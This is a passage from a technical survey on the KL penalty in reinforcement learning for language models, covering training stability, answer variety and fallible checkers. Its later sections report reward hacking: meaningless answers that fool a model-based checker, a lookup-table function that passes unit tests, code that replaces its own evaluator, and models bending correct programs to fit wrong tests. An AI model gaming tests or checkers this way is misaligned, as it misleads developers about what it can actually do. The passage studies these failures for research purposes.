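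| Length of string | Wrong outputs with the KL penalty | Wrong outputs without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

Without the KL penalty, the error rose during training. The runs with and without the penalty both used clipping, so clipping alone wasn't enough to keep the error from rising here. Kaddour calls the KL term GRPO's main stabiliser when rewards are sparse.

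This evidence supports a different penalty from the one developers have been dropping. Its reference changes with every batch, so, like clipping, it limits how far the model moves only within a batch. With one update per batch, it would have no effect.

Much of the stabilising came from the KL term on groups whose outputs all received the same reward. Early in training, about 90% of the groups contained no correct output, so every output in them had an advantage of zero. These groups have no effect on the first pass over the batch, but on later passes the policy has moved, and their KL term pulls it back towards the snapshot. When Kaddour removed all groups with equal rewards, the final error at length 8 rose from 6.3% to 29.7%, averaged over 30 runs. These runs used 32 outputs per group, whereas those in the table used 8.

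Many recipes for mathematics filter out these groups. *Scaling Up RL* does so, and its penalty therefore acted only on problems with mixed results. Results from two-layer transformers are not enough to tell whether keeping these groups would help stabilize the training of a large pretrained model.

Kaddour's own method builds the restraint into the update. For each group, it computes a target by multiplying each response's probability under the snapshot by a factor that depends on its reward, then trains the policy to match that target. This is the earlier exponential formula, with the latest snapshot as the reference and only the sampled responses as options. Once the policy matches the target, the gradient is zero, so more passes over the same batch don't change the policy further. At length 10, the method had an error of 7.4%, compared with over 99% for a version without the snapshot in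 the target.

Kaddour also compared the method with GRPO on language models of about 1.5 billion parameters, including the checkpoint from which NVIDIA started. That checkpoint scored about 0.81 with GRPO and 0.96 with the new method on a graph-colouring task for which the listed settings include no KL penalty. A reasoning checkpoint can therefore learn for a while under plain GRPO without a reference model, although this was one narrow task with far less training than NVIDIA's.

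### Other ways to keep a run stable

The simplest way to avoid training on old data is to make one update per batch and then sample again. Hu and colleagues trained this way, and their run without a KL penalty stayed stable. This makes training slower because the training machines must wait for the slowest responses, and large runs use asynchronous systems to avoid that wait. It also doesn't remove the mismatch between the sampling and training software.

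Clipping takes less computation, but the calculations above show that it lets some large updates through. It may also be unnecessary when the data are fresh. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed the ratio and the clipping from GRPO but kept the KL penalty. They trained three instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 school-level problems. With the ratio and clipping removed, the average score over five English mathematics tests rose from 25.6% to 26.5% for the smallest model, from 37.3% to 38.3% for the largest, and from 20.1% to 20.2% for the third. The differences are small, but they give no sign that removing clipping did harm. Every variant in the paper that keeps GRPO's other parts also keeps the KL penalty, so the results don't show what would happen with neither clipping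 nor the penalty.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* goes after old data directly by discarding some of it. For each response with a negative advantage, the software averages the log of the old probability over the current one across all tokens. If the average exceeds a threshold $\delta$, the response drops out of the reward part of the objective:

$$M = 0 \quad \text{if} \quad A < 0 \;\text{ and }\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)} > \delta, \qquad M = 1 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

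Here $T$ is the number of tokens. The old probabilities come directly from the sampling program, so the test covers both the delay and the software mismatch. In the earlier example, where every ratio was 0.99, the average is 0.01. The mask doesn't apply to the KL term, so a discarded response can still pull the policy towards the reference model.

DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that a mistake it would no longer make can mislead it. When Carrino and colleagues discarded all the mistakes, training only on responses that did better than their group's average, the smallest model's score fell from 19.8% before training to 17.0%. DeepSeek's mask discards only the mistakes the model would no longer make, and DeepSeek reports that it steadied some runs that were otherwise unstable.

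Two further measures deal with the software mismatch. DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A small arithmetic difference can make the router choose different subnetworks in the sampler and the trainer, so the update changes weights that weren't used to generate the token. DeepSeek records the sampler's choices and makes the trainer use them. The paper calls this crucial for stability, and DeepSeek has done it since a model released in March 2025.

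The other measure, which DeepSeek uses, is to apply the sampler's token exclusions in the trainer as well. Some sampling methods exclude the least likely tokens, which keeps rare tokens out of the training data and removes one source of large updates. But the sampler then divides the excluded probability among the remaining tokens, and unless the trainer does the same, their probabilities differ. If the excluded tokens had a total probability of 5%, every ratio would start at 0.95 before any learning.

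Other teams correct the importance weights instead, and Kaddour describes two such methods. The ScaleRL project caps the weights, and its researchers found that older data made training less efficient but didn't lower the level of performance it eventually reached. IcePop ignores any token whose probabilities under the sampler and the trainer differ too much.

A small learning rate keeps the policy that samples closer to the policy that learns, so a given delay does less harm. But it doesn't guarantee stability. Shah and colleagues used a rate of $10^{-6}$, half of NVIDIA's, and their runs on old data still became unstable without a penalty. None of these experiments varies the learning rate both with and without the penalty, so we don't yet know how far a lower rate can replace it.

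Only two of the results, the old-data runs and the visual-spatial one, show training failing when a penalty towards a frozen model is switched off and the other settings stay fixed. Both show that those setups needed some restraint and that this penalty supplied it. Neither paper reports repeating the failed runs at $\beta = 0$ with a substitute, such as DeepSeek's mask or capped importance weights, so it is unclear whether the setups needed this penalty in particular. *DeepSeek-V3.2* comes closest, since it combines several substitutes with a penalty that can be weak or absent for mathematics, but it gives no figures that separate their effects.

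## Whether the penalty keeps answers varied

A model's responses can grow more alike even when training is stable. This matters even if accuracy is the only goal, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same problem. It also matters when sampling many responses and keeping the best one.

### How training loses alternatives

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, work out how sampling one token changes the score of every token. If the policy samples token $v$ with advantage $A$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, then

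$$\Delta z_v = \eta A\,(1-\pi(v)), \qquad \Delta z_u = -\eta A\,\pi(u) \;\text{ for every other token } u$$

When the advantage is positive, the score of $v$ rises and every other score falls, including the scores of tokens that would also have led to a correct answer. A negative advantage does the opposite.

The same rule applies to whole responses if we treat each one as a single choice. In the earlier problem of adding the numbers from 1 to 20, the policy paired the numbers in 20% of responses, added them in order in 5%, and was wrong in 75%. Suppose a group of eight contains two pairings and six wrong answers. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the updates to the score for adding in order cancel and that score stays the same. Its probability still changes, because the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Early on it rises slightly, since the wrong answers lose more probability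 than pairing gains. Once pairing is more common than wrong answers, each such group lowers the probability of adding in order, even though that method is also correct.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. If the policy solves a problem with probability $\mu$, and a particular correct method has probability $\tau$, the chance that a group of $N$ changes the policy without containing that method is

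$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

For adding in order, this is 30% with groups of 2, 56% with groups of 8 (a common size) and 19% with groups of 32. The risk is lower with groups of 2 because most of them have equal rewards and change nothing, and lower with groups of 32 because they usually include the rarer method.

As the policy improves, fewer groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. At a success rate of 95%, about 66% of groups of eight are entirely correct, and at 99%, about 92% are. Every answer in these groups has an advantage of zero, so without a penalty, training on the problem almost stops and the rarer method stays at whatever probability it has fallen to. On a harder problem, the policy may stop producing the only method that works. Every group is then entirely wrong, so no answer earns a reward that could bring the method back.

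Yao and colleagues argue that longer training can reverse this. When the favoured token is close to certain, its score hardly rises any more, and a token with a higher average reward can take probability from it if sampled by chance. But two methods that always give the right answer get the same reward, so the reward gives the rarer one no advantage.

### Entropy, variety of solutions and pass@k

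Researchers measure this narrowing in several ways that don't always agree. *Token entropy* is $-\sum p\ln p$, summed over the possible next tokens and averaged over positions. It is 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely, 0.33 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and zero when one token is certain. *Entropy collapse* means that this average falls close to zero early in training.

Entropy is different from variety of solutions. A policy that splits its probability evenly between "so" and "therefore" in every sentence has high entropy even if it uses only one method. A policy that splits its probability evenly between two methods at one token, and gives the other 999 tokens probability 1, has an average entropy of just 0.0007 nats per token.

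*Pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ responses solves, measures neither directly. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. The table shows a test with two problems.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 98.1% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45.1% | 53.1% |

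Accuracy on a single attempt doubles, but 64 attempts now solve problem B only 6% of the time, down from 96%.

On any single problem, pass@k goes up whenever pass@1 does, so losing a second method can't lower pass@k on that problem if the first method still works. Average pass@k across problems falls only when the policy becomes less likely to solve some of them, perhaps because they need a method that training on other problems has suppressed.

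Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes in which only one sequence of moves counted as correct, which left no alternative correct solutions to lose. After GRPO training with group sizes from 4 to 128, pass@1 was between 65.6% and 75.8% and pass@256 was between 67.3% and 76.9%, so the model did hardly better with 256 attempts than with one.

For mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO in groups of 8 and tested on six sets of problems. Average pass@1 rose from 10.9% to 37.3%, while pass@256 fell from 70.5% to 64.1%.

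### Three views of the penalty

The case that a penalty preserves variety starts from an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025):

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first term, $H$, is the policy's entropy, so the penalty rewards varied responses. The second term favours responses to which the reference model gives a high probability. The paper proves that the best policy gives every response a probability above zero if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. This guarantee is weak, since a probability of $10^{-43}$ is also above zero. NVIDIA's researchers make a more practical claim, that a small penalty sustains entropy over a long training run.

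Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, argue that the usual penalty causes the narrowing. Under the exponential formula for the best policy, a response that has zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. They show that adding an entropy bonus doesn't change this. They conclude that the policy is limited to what the reference model already does, and recommend penalising the divergence from reference to policy instead.

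The mathematics is right, but it matters little for real models, because a softmax gives every token some probability. The effect depends on how strongly the penalty suppresses unlikely solutions, and at the paper's coefficient of 0.001 it suppresses them almost not at all in the optimal policy. The more serious obstacle, with or without a penalty, is that such solutions hardly ever appear in a group of sampled answers.

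GX-Chen and colleagues disagree with both camps. They argue that a policy that ends up giving one kind of answer is often the correct solution to the stated problem, because the optimal policy magnifies slight differences in reward when $\beta$ is small and never favours the rarer of two equally rewarded answers.

They also argue that, contrary to the common intuition, neither direction of the KL divergence forces a language model to choose between the peaks of a distribution, because the model is flexible enough to match them all. Textbooks call the divergence from policy to reference, or *reverse KL*, mode-seeking, and the other direction, *forward KL*, mass-covering. These names describe what happens when we fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, and forward KL stretches it over both. A forward KL penalty also would not restore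 the balance between equally rewarded answers.

In their simplest experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The policy that maximizes the objective would have kept the original model's odds. The objective therefore explains why training didn't make the two answers equally likely, but the near-total loss of one answer must come from the optimization process.

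### Why the direction can still matter during training

A forward KL penalty does much more than a reverse KL penalty to restore a method that the policy has nearly abandoned. Suppose the policy now pairs the numbers almost every time and adds them in order once in a million responses, while the reference model adds them in order in 5% of responses. Averaged over samples, a reverse KL penalty raises the score of the rare method by about $0.000012\beta$ per update. A forward KL penalty raises it by $0.05\beta$, about 4,000 times as much. The choice of direction can therefore affect a run that stops long before the end point, even if GX-Chen and colleagues are right about the end point itself.

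This advantage is hard to use when the policy generates the responses. The rare method appears once in a million samples, with a weight of about $50{,}000\beta$, so in practice the penalty never pulls the policy toward it. If the reference model generates the responses, the method appears once in 20 samples.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sample responses to every problem from the reference model before training, and separate the problems it almost always solves from the rest. On the rest, the model trains on reward with no penalty. On the problems it almost always solves, it trains on a stored correct response to keep the divergence from reference to policy small. This amounts to ordinary supervised training on the model's own earlier solution. Because the responses are sampled in advance, the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory during training.

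In their experiments on mathematics and writing SQL queries, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, both this version and one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence beat GRPO on pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@k fell in runs with a reverse KL penalty and in runs with no penalty. But the method simultaneously changes the direction of the divergence, the source of the responses and the choice of problems to penalise, so any of the three could account for the gain. The calculation above suggests it was the source of the responses.

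Deng and colleagues kept sampling from the policy. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems and generated 2,048 responses to each test problem. Their simpler method, RAPO-light, swaps the direction of the penalty. The full method, RAPO, also flattens the reference model's probabilities where the reward is low, to make the policy explore more there. The table shows pass@1024.

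| Model and test | Original model | GRPO, usual penalty | RAPO-light | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, AIME 2024 | 64.6% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 63.0% |
| 3B, AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 64.6% | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 77.7% | 74.4% | 68.8% | 80.9% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 64.6% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 71.4% |

The paper calculates the gains it highlights from the better of the two versions in each row. Swapping only the direction of the KL penalty helped on AIME 2025 but made the larger model clearly worse on AIME 2024. Each test has about 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than 3 points. The new objective also includes an entropy bonus, and the paper has no run without a penalty for comparison.

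Nor did the usual penalty confine the model as the theory predicts. Deng and colleagues picked out the problems that the original model had failed 2,048 times. The 7B model trained with the usual penalty scored 25% on those from AIME 2024, and RAPO scored 35%. (The scores in the table imply at most six such problems, and fresh samples from the original model might have solved one or two of them as well.)

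It is also somewhat unclear what the two runs minimised. The baseline is standard GRPO, which puts $k_3$ in the loss, and the gradient of $k_3$ is already, on average, that of a forward KL penalty at each token. The replacement puts $r\ln r - r + 1$ in the loss, where $r$ is again the reference probability divided by the policy's. If the software differentiates this in the usual way, a sampled token gets a weight of $\beta\, r\ln r$. For a token whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, the weight is $196\beta$, compared with $49\beta$ for $k_3$. The experiment may therefore have compared two strengths of the same pull towards tokens that the policy has made less likely.

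*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) trace the loss of variety to the direction of a different divergence. Training with a reverse KL penalty minimises the divergence from the policy to the ideal solution. Reversing the direction would require samples from the ideal solution, which nobody has. *Beyond Mode Collapse* therefore builds a target from the rewards of each group's responses and trains the policy to match it. The target can balance the methods that appear in a group, but it can't include a method that none of the responses used.

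### Paying more for the rarer answer

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that the ideal solution is itself varied. Their method is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Among the good responses in a batch, it picks as an anchor the response $z$ that the reference model finds most likely. Every other good response $y$ then gets the reward

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\left(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$$

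In the addition problem at $\beta = 0.1$, pairing keeps its reward of 1, and adding in order gets $1 + 0.1\ln 4$, or about 1.14. The bonus exactly offsets the higher probability of pairing under the reference model, so the best policy uses pairing and adding in order equally often. This approach still requires a reference model and keeps the KL penalty in the objective.

In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, the model learned in many MARA runs to produce both about equally often while keeping the format correct. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat, scored by a learned reward model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 with GRPO, 4.14 with MARA and a reverse KL penalty, and 4.62 with MARA and a forward KL penalty. The standard errors are about 0.25, so the difference between 3.96 and 4.14 could easily be chance. Both MARA versions also scored higher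 than GRPO on a second reward model that was not used in training. In a third test, on designing drug-like molecules, MARA produced slightly more distinct high-scoring molecules.

None of these tests involves mathematics problems or code. The formula balances individual texts rather than methods, which is a problem for long solutions. Adding 100 tokens of padding to a correct solution lowers its log-probability by 36 nats if the reference model gives those tokens an average probability of about 0.7. At $\beta = 0.1$, the padding would earn a bonus of 3.6, more than three times the reward for a correct answer. At $\beta = 0.001$, the padding bonus is a harmless 0.036, but the bonus for the rarer addition method shrinks to 0.0014. Using MARA on mathematics would probably require a way to tell a new method from a new wording.

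*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward for an outcome by the policy's probability of that outcome, so that a correct answer gets a larger reward when it is rare. This correction doesn't use a reference model. A KL penalty is then optional, and only controls how close the policy stays to its starting point.

### Protecting rare tokens

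Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, applied a KL penalty to a small number of tokens. They found that GRPO gradually eliminates unlikely uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Adding a general entropy bonus made training collapse sooner and raised the probability of words irrelevant to the solution, such as "cost" and "fine".

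The method relies on the observation that useful rare words tend to be more probable than irrelevant ones. At each position, it discards every token less than 2% as likely as the top choice and rescales the rest to form a *proxy distribution*. If the top token has a probability of 0.80, the cut-off is 0.016, so the method keeps "wait" at 0.03 and discards "cost" at 0.001.

The penalty is the divergence from the proxy to the policy, and it applies only when the sampled token is among the least probable 0.5% or 1% in the batch, has survived the filter, and has a negative advantage. Because so few tokens qualify, the coefficient can be 1.0, a thousand times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. The penalty helps prevent the loss of rare tokens without tying the model to its starting point, because the proxy comes from the policy itself.

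With this method, Qwen3-14B-Base reached an average accuracy of 60.17% on five mathematics tests, which the paper reports as a 2.66% improvement over earlier methods. A separate run on Qwen2.5-32B stayed stable for 3,000 steps and 81,204 GPU-hours. These results suggest the method keeps the model learning for longer, but average accuracy doesn't show whether the model can still solve a problem in several ways.

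### Methods that need no reference model

To prevent entropy collapse, DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, a change usually called *clip-higher*. An upper limit mostly restrains rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach either limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. If a token starts at 0.01 and rises by the maximum allowed in each of ten successive batches, it reaches 0.062 under the usual limit and 0.118 under DAPO's.

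Plyusov and colleagues compared full DAPO, which removes the KL penalty and makes other changes, with plain GRPO on three models. DAPO raised pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 69.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.1% to 76.1% on Qwen3-4B-Base, but lowered it from 59.9% to 54.2% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Their own method, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the share of correct responses in the group. With the recommended $\gamma$ of 0.5, a group with seven correct responses out of eight keeps 35% of its usual weight, and a group with one correct response keeps 94%. This slows training on problems the policy already solves, where further updates mostly strengthen the method it already favours, but it doesn't single out rare methods within a group. Adding this weighting to GRPO, DAPO and a third algorithm on the three models raised pass@256 in all nine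 cases, by 3.9 points on average, and never lowered average pass@1 in mathematics.

The same researchers also ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with and without a KL penalty, the most direct test of whether the penalty helps. "Other tasks" are instruction following, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Differential smoothing is a published method for reducing the same loss of variety in answers.

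| Training | Mathematics pass@1 | Mathematics pass@256 | Other tasks pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.9% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% | 60.0% |
| With an entropy bonus | 37.8% | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| With a lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% | 57.9% |
| F-GRPO | 38.6% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7% | 73.8% | 68.3% |
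| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 67.3% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 61.7% |

The KL penalty raised pass@256 in mathematics by 7.9 points and barely lowered pass@1. This contradicts the claim that the usual penalty causes the narrowing, at least in this setup. It also conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that a reverse KL penalty did even worse than no penalty on tasks unlike the training problems. Here, the penalty raised scores on such tasks by 4.1 points. The two groups may have used different coefficients or estimators, and either could affect the results.

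Much of the penalty's benefit may come from changing the model less. A lower learning rate recovered 5.1 of the 7.9 points without any penalty. Training with groups of 2, most of which produce no update, gave an even higher pass@256 but the lowest pass@1 of any trained model in the table.

The penalty is therefore one of several ways to keep answers varied, and rarely the obvious choice. In mathematics, F-GRPO gave a higher pass@1 but a slightly lower pass@256, and it needs no extra memory or sampling. Groups of 32 gave the best pass@1 but needed four times as many responses. A penalty makes more sense for a team that already keeps a reference model for stability, since it then preserves variety without further overhead, but it won't make rare solutions common.

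## When the checker can be fooled

Liu and colleagues' argument for dropping the KL penalty holds only if the program that checks the answers is accurate. A checker can reject a correct response (a *false negative*) or accept a wrong one (a *false positive*). False negatives waste good responses, but false positives are more dangerous because training makes the model produce more of whatever the checker accepts.

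### Checkers for mathematics

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs that compare a final answer with the known one. They had language models answer 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were right. Human annotators agreed closely with GPT-4o on a sample of 1,000. When a strong reasoning model wrote the answers, over 99% of those the programs accepted were correct, but the programs accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. On general science questions, they accepted fewer than 60% of the correct answers.

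The programs reject correct answers that are written differently from the answer key, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". Suppose two of four responses are correct and the program accepts only one. The rewards are then 1, 0, 0, 0, and the other correct response gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the wrong ones.

This problem gets worse as models improve and move on to harder questions, which tend to have more complicated answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied answers such as matrices, intervals and piecewise functions in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They collected 168 cases in which a popular rule-based program and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer matched the key. O3's verdict matched the human label in 94% of them.

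False negatives give the policy little to exploit. At worst, it learns to write answers in a form that the program accepts. The low rate of false positives therefore supports dropping the penalty when a rule-based program checks short answers. Results from training are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o rescore responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and the rule-based reward stayed close to GPT-4o's.

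They then tried to recover the missed answers by adding a language model to recheck whatever the program had rejected. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second checker, the policy's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. Next, they fine-tuned the second checker to recognise correct answers better. On a fixed set of responses that the program had rejected, it then recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

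In training, however, the better, fine-tuned checker gave worse results. After about 450 iterations the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to give meaningless answers that the checker accepted, some just one symbol long. The best checkpoint scored only 55.6%. On another training set, using this checker lowered the score from 58.7% to 55.5%.

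A fixed test set can't predict this failure, because ordinary responses hardly ever contain such answers. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote 13 kinds of deceptive answer and measured how often each checker accepted them. The off-the-shelf checker accepted 21.7% of the answers that opened with a misleading statement, and fine-tuning raised that rate to 35.0%. The policy didn't exploit the off-the-shelf checker in their run, but they suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness.

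A third checker gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. It accepted at most 1.1% of the deceptive answers in the six main categories. During policy training, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

### Tests for code

Unit tests check a program on a few inputs, so a wrong program can pass them. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, and the tests use 1, 4 and 20. This function passes all three:

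```python
def total(n):
    return {1: 1, 4: 10, 20: 210}[n]
```

A function that looks up the expected results in a list earns the full reward, even though it fails for every input $n$ that the tests don't cover. A policy can write such a function if the problem statement gives the test values, or if the program can read them while it runs. Incomplete tests also reward programs with ordinary bugs, such as one that fails only on very large inputs.

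A model may also be able to edit the tests. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a training environment with LeetCode programming problems in which a submitted program can replace the function that evaluates it. A wrong program can then receive as much reward as a correct one. The researchers added this loophole deliberately, because code models had tampered with tests and evaluators in earlier work.

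*Countdown-Code* (2026) measures how often models cheat after training on a task designed to make cheating possible. On LeetCode problems, which were not part of that task, 14% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs that passed the visible tests were cheating, compared with 10% for both Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3-8B. All three models cheated more on HumanEval, an easier set of problems. The habit can therefore carry over to new problems, though these rates don't measure how common cheating is after ordinary training.

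Sometimes the test is wrong. *COBALT* (2026) gave models feedback from incorrect test cases to see whether they would keep a correct program or change it to fit. Even the latest models changed it in a considerable number of cases. The trials involved no training, so a KL penalty could not have helped.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports the idea that false positives do more harm. The researchers built an exact verifier for a set of tasks, so they knew the true reward of every response, and then made seven faulty versions. In every repeated run, training with a version that accepted responses too readily led to a lower true reward than training with the exact verifier. A second overly generous version, with a different fault, was exploited even more.

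### What the penalty did for learned reward models

Researchers studied this problem first in RLHF, where the reward model is always imperfect. The standard reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then trained policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. It roughly followed

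$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and any further movement makes the policy worse.

At a given divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the score a policy got from the smaller model but did not improve its gold score. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend on their settings.

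The exponential formula for the ideal policy suggests why a weak penalty offers little protection, because the effect of any error in the reward grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result and connects it to the failures Gao and colleagues observed.

A stronger penalty can also hold back exploration. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports this effect in a one-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, where larger values of $\beta$ kept the policy closer to its starting point. The paper argues that the penalty restrains movement in every direction, when only some directions lead to responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. Its method suppresses only updates in those directions, and reached a higher peak gold score than any of the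 penalties tested.

Resetting the reference model gives the policy more freedom. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested resets on the same summarising task, again with a gold reward model. For a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the policy's summaries scored higher than the reference summaries under the gold model 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference model and 78.1% with resets. Resets also helped two of the three other models tested, and made almost no difference to the third.

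Resets are equivalent to a smaller $\beta$ in the ideal solution, but in these experiments they worked better than either a smaller $\beta$ or one that shrank during training. Ackermann and colleagues think that training for longer before each reset moves the policy to a region where the reward model is more accurate, and that the new reference then keeps it there. On general instruction following, resets slightly beat the ordinary penalty at 0.5 billion parameters, but lost by 0.5 points at 1.5 billion and by 3.6 points at 3 billion. Ackermann and colleagues didn't test resets on mathematics.

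### The penalty with a good checker and a bad one

For mathematics, Ackermann and colleagues compared the KL penalty with *gradient regularisation*. This method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's own gradient:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, with no KL term. Its gradient is large where a small change in the weights changes the reward a lot. They argue that true quality changes gradually between similar responses, so a reward that jumps between near-identical responses is probably wrong. An exploit would then tend to be a narrow peak in the reward, and gradient regularisation steers training towards broader peaks. Their proof assumes continuous actions, so it doesn't strictly apply to a model that picks discrete tokens.

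The software computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. It uses the difference between the two gradients to make the correction. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so a whole step took about 1% longer. The method doesn't need a reference model.

They trained two Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K word problems, with each of two checkers. One checker was a rule that compared the final answer with the known number. The other was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judge, which read the known answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the true accuracy on test questions.

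| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, $\beta$ = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the judge scored answers and nothing restrained the policy, the larger model ended far below its starting accuracy. Unrestrained policies raised their scores from the judge by adding stray brackets and formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to the larger model. When the rule scored answers instead, the same penalty reduced accuracy by 8 points for the smaller model and half a point for the larger one. Whether the penalty helped depended on the checker, as follows from Liu and colleagues' argument.

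The penalty may have helped the larger model more because that model already solved many of the problems. Suppose the judge gives an exploit a 5 and an honest solution a 4, a difference of 0.5 in reward. At $\beta = 0.05$, the exponential formula multiplies the exploit's odds relative to the honest solution by 22,000. Honest solutions remain more common only if the starting model writes them more than 22,000 times as often as the exploit, which is easier at an accuracy of 37.5% than at 3%. Two models are too few to confirm this explanation, and the smaller model's low starting accuracy may partly reflect trouble with the required format.

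The comparison is also not entirely fair to the KL penalty. The researchers took $\beta = 0.05$ from their RLHF experiments without tuning it for mathematics. This value is fifty times the one in *DeepSeek-R1*, so the loss of 8 points isn't evidence against a small penalty. They didn't tune the strength of gradient regularisation either, but they tried two learning rates for it and for training with no restraint. They repeated each run three times for the smaller model and report no repeats for the larger one.

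Even the rule-based reward had a weakness, because it gave up to 2 points for a correct answer but up to 3 for format. Without regularisation, the smaller model earned nearly the full format reward but lost accuracy, while the regularised model followed the format slightly less well and solved more problems. Lowering the format reward might be a simpler remedy.

On the harder MATH problems, Ackermann and colleagues compared gradient regularisation only with plain GRPO, which has no restraint. Gradient regularisation raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 46.3% to 57.6%, while plain GRPO raised it to 54.8%. On the hardest fifth of the questions, plain GRPO rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. The researchers call this reward hacking, because training focused on the easy questions. That seems too loose a use of the term, since accuracy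 fell over the same period in every group of questions except the easiest, which looks more like a general decline late in training than an exploit.

It is unclear whether gradient regularisation would work against exploits in code. The researchers acknowledge that the method could favour a broad peak that is wrong. A program that replaces its own evaluator might be such a case, since it earns full marks whatever the rest of the code is.

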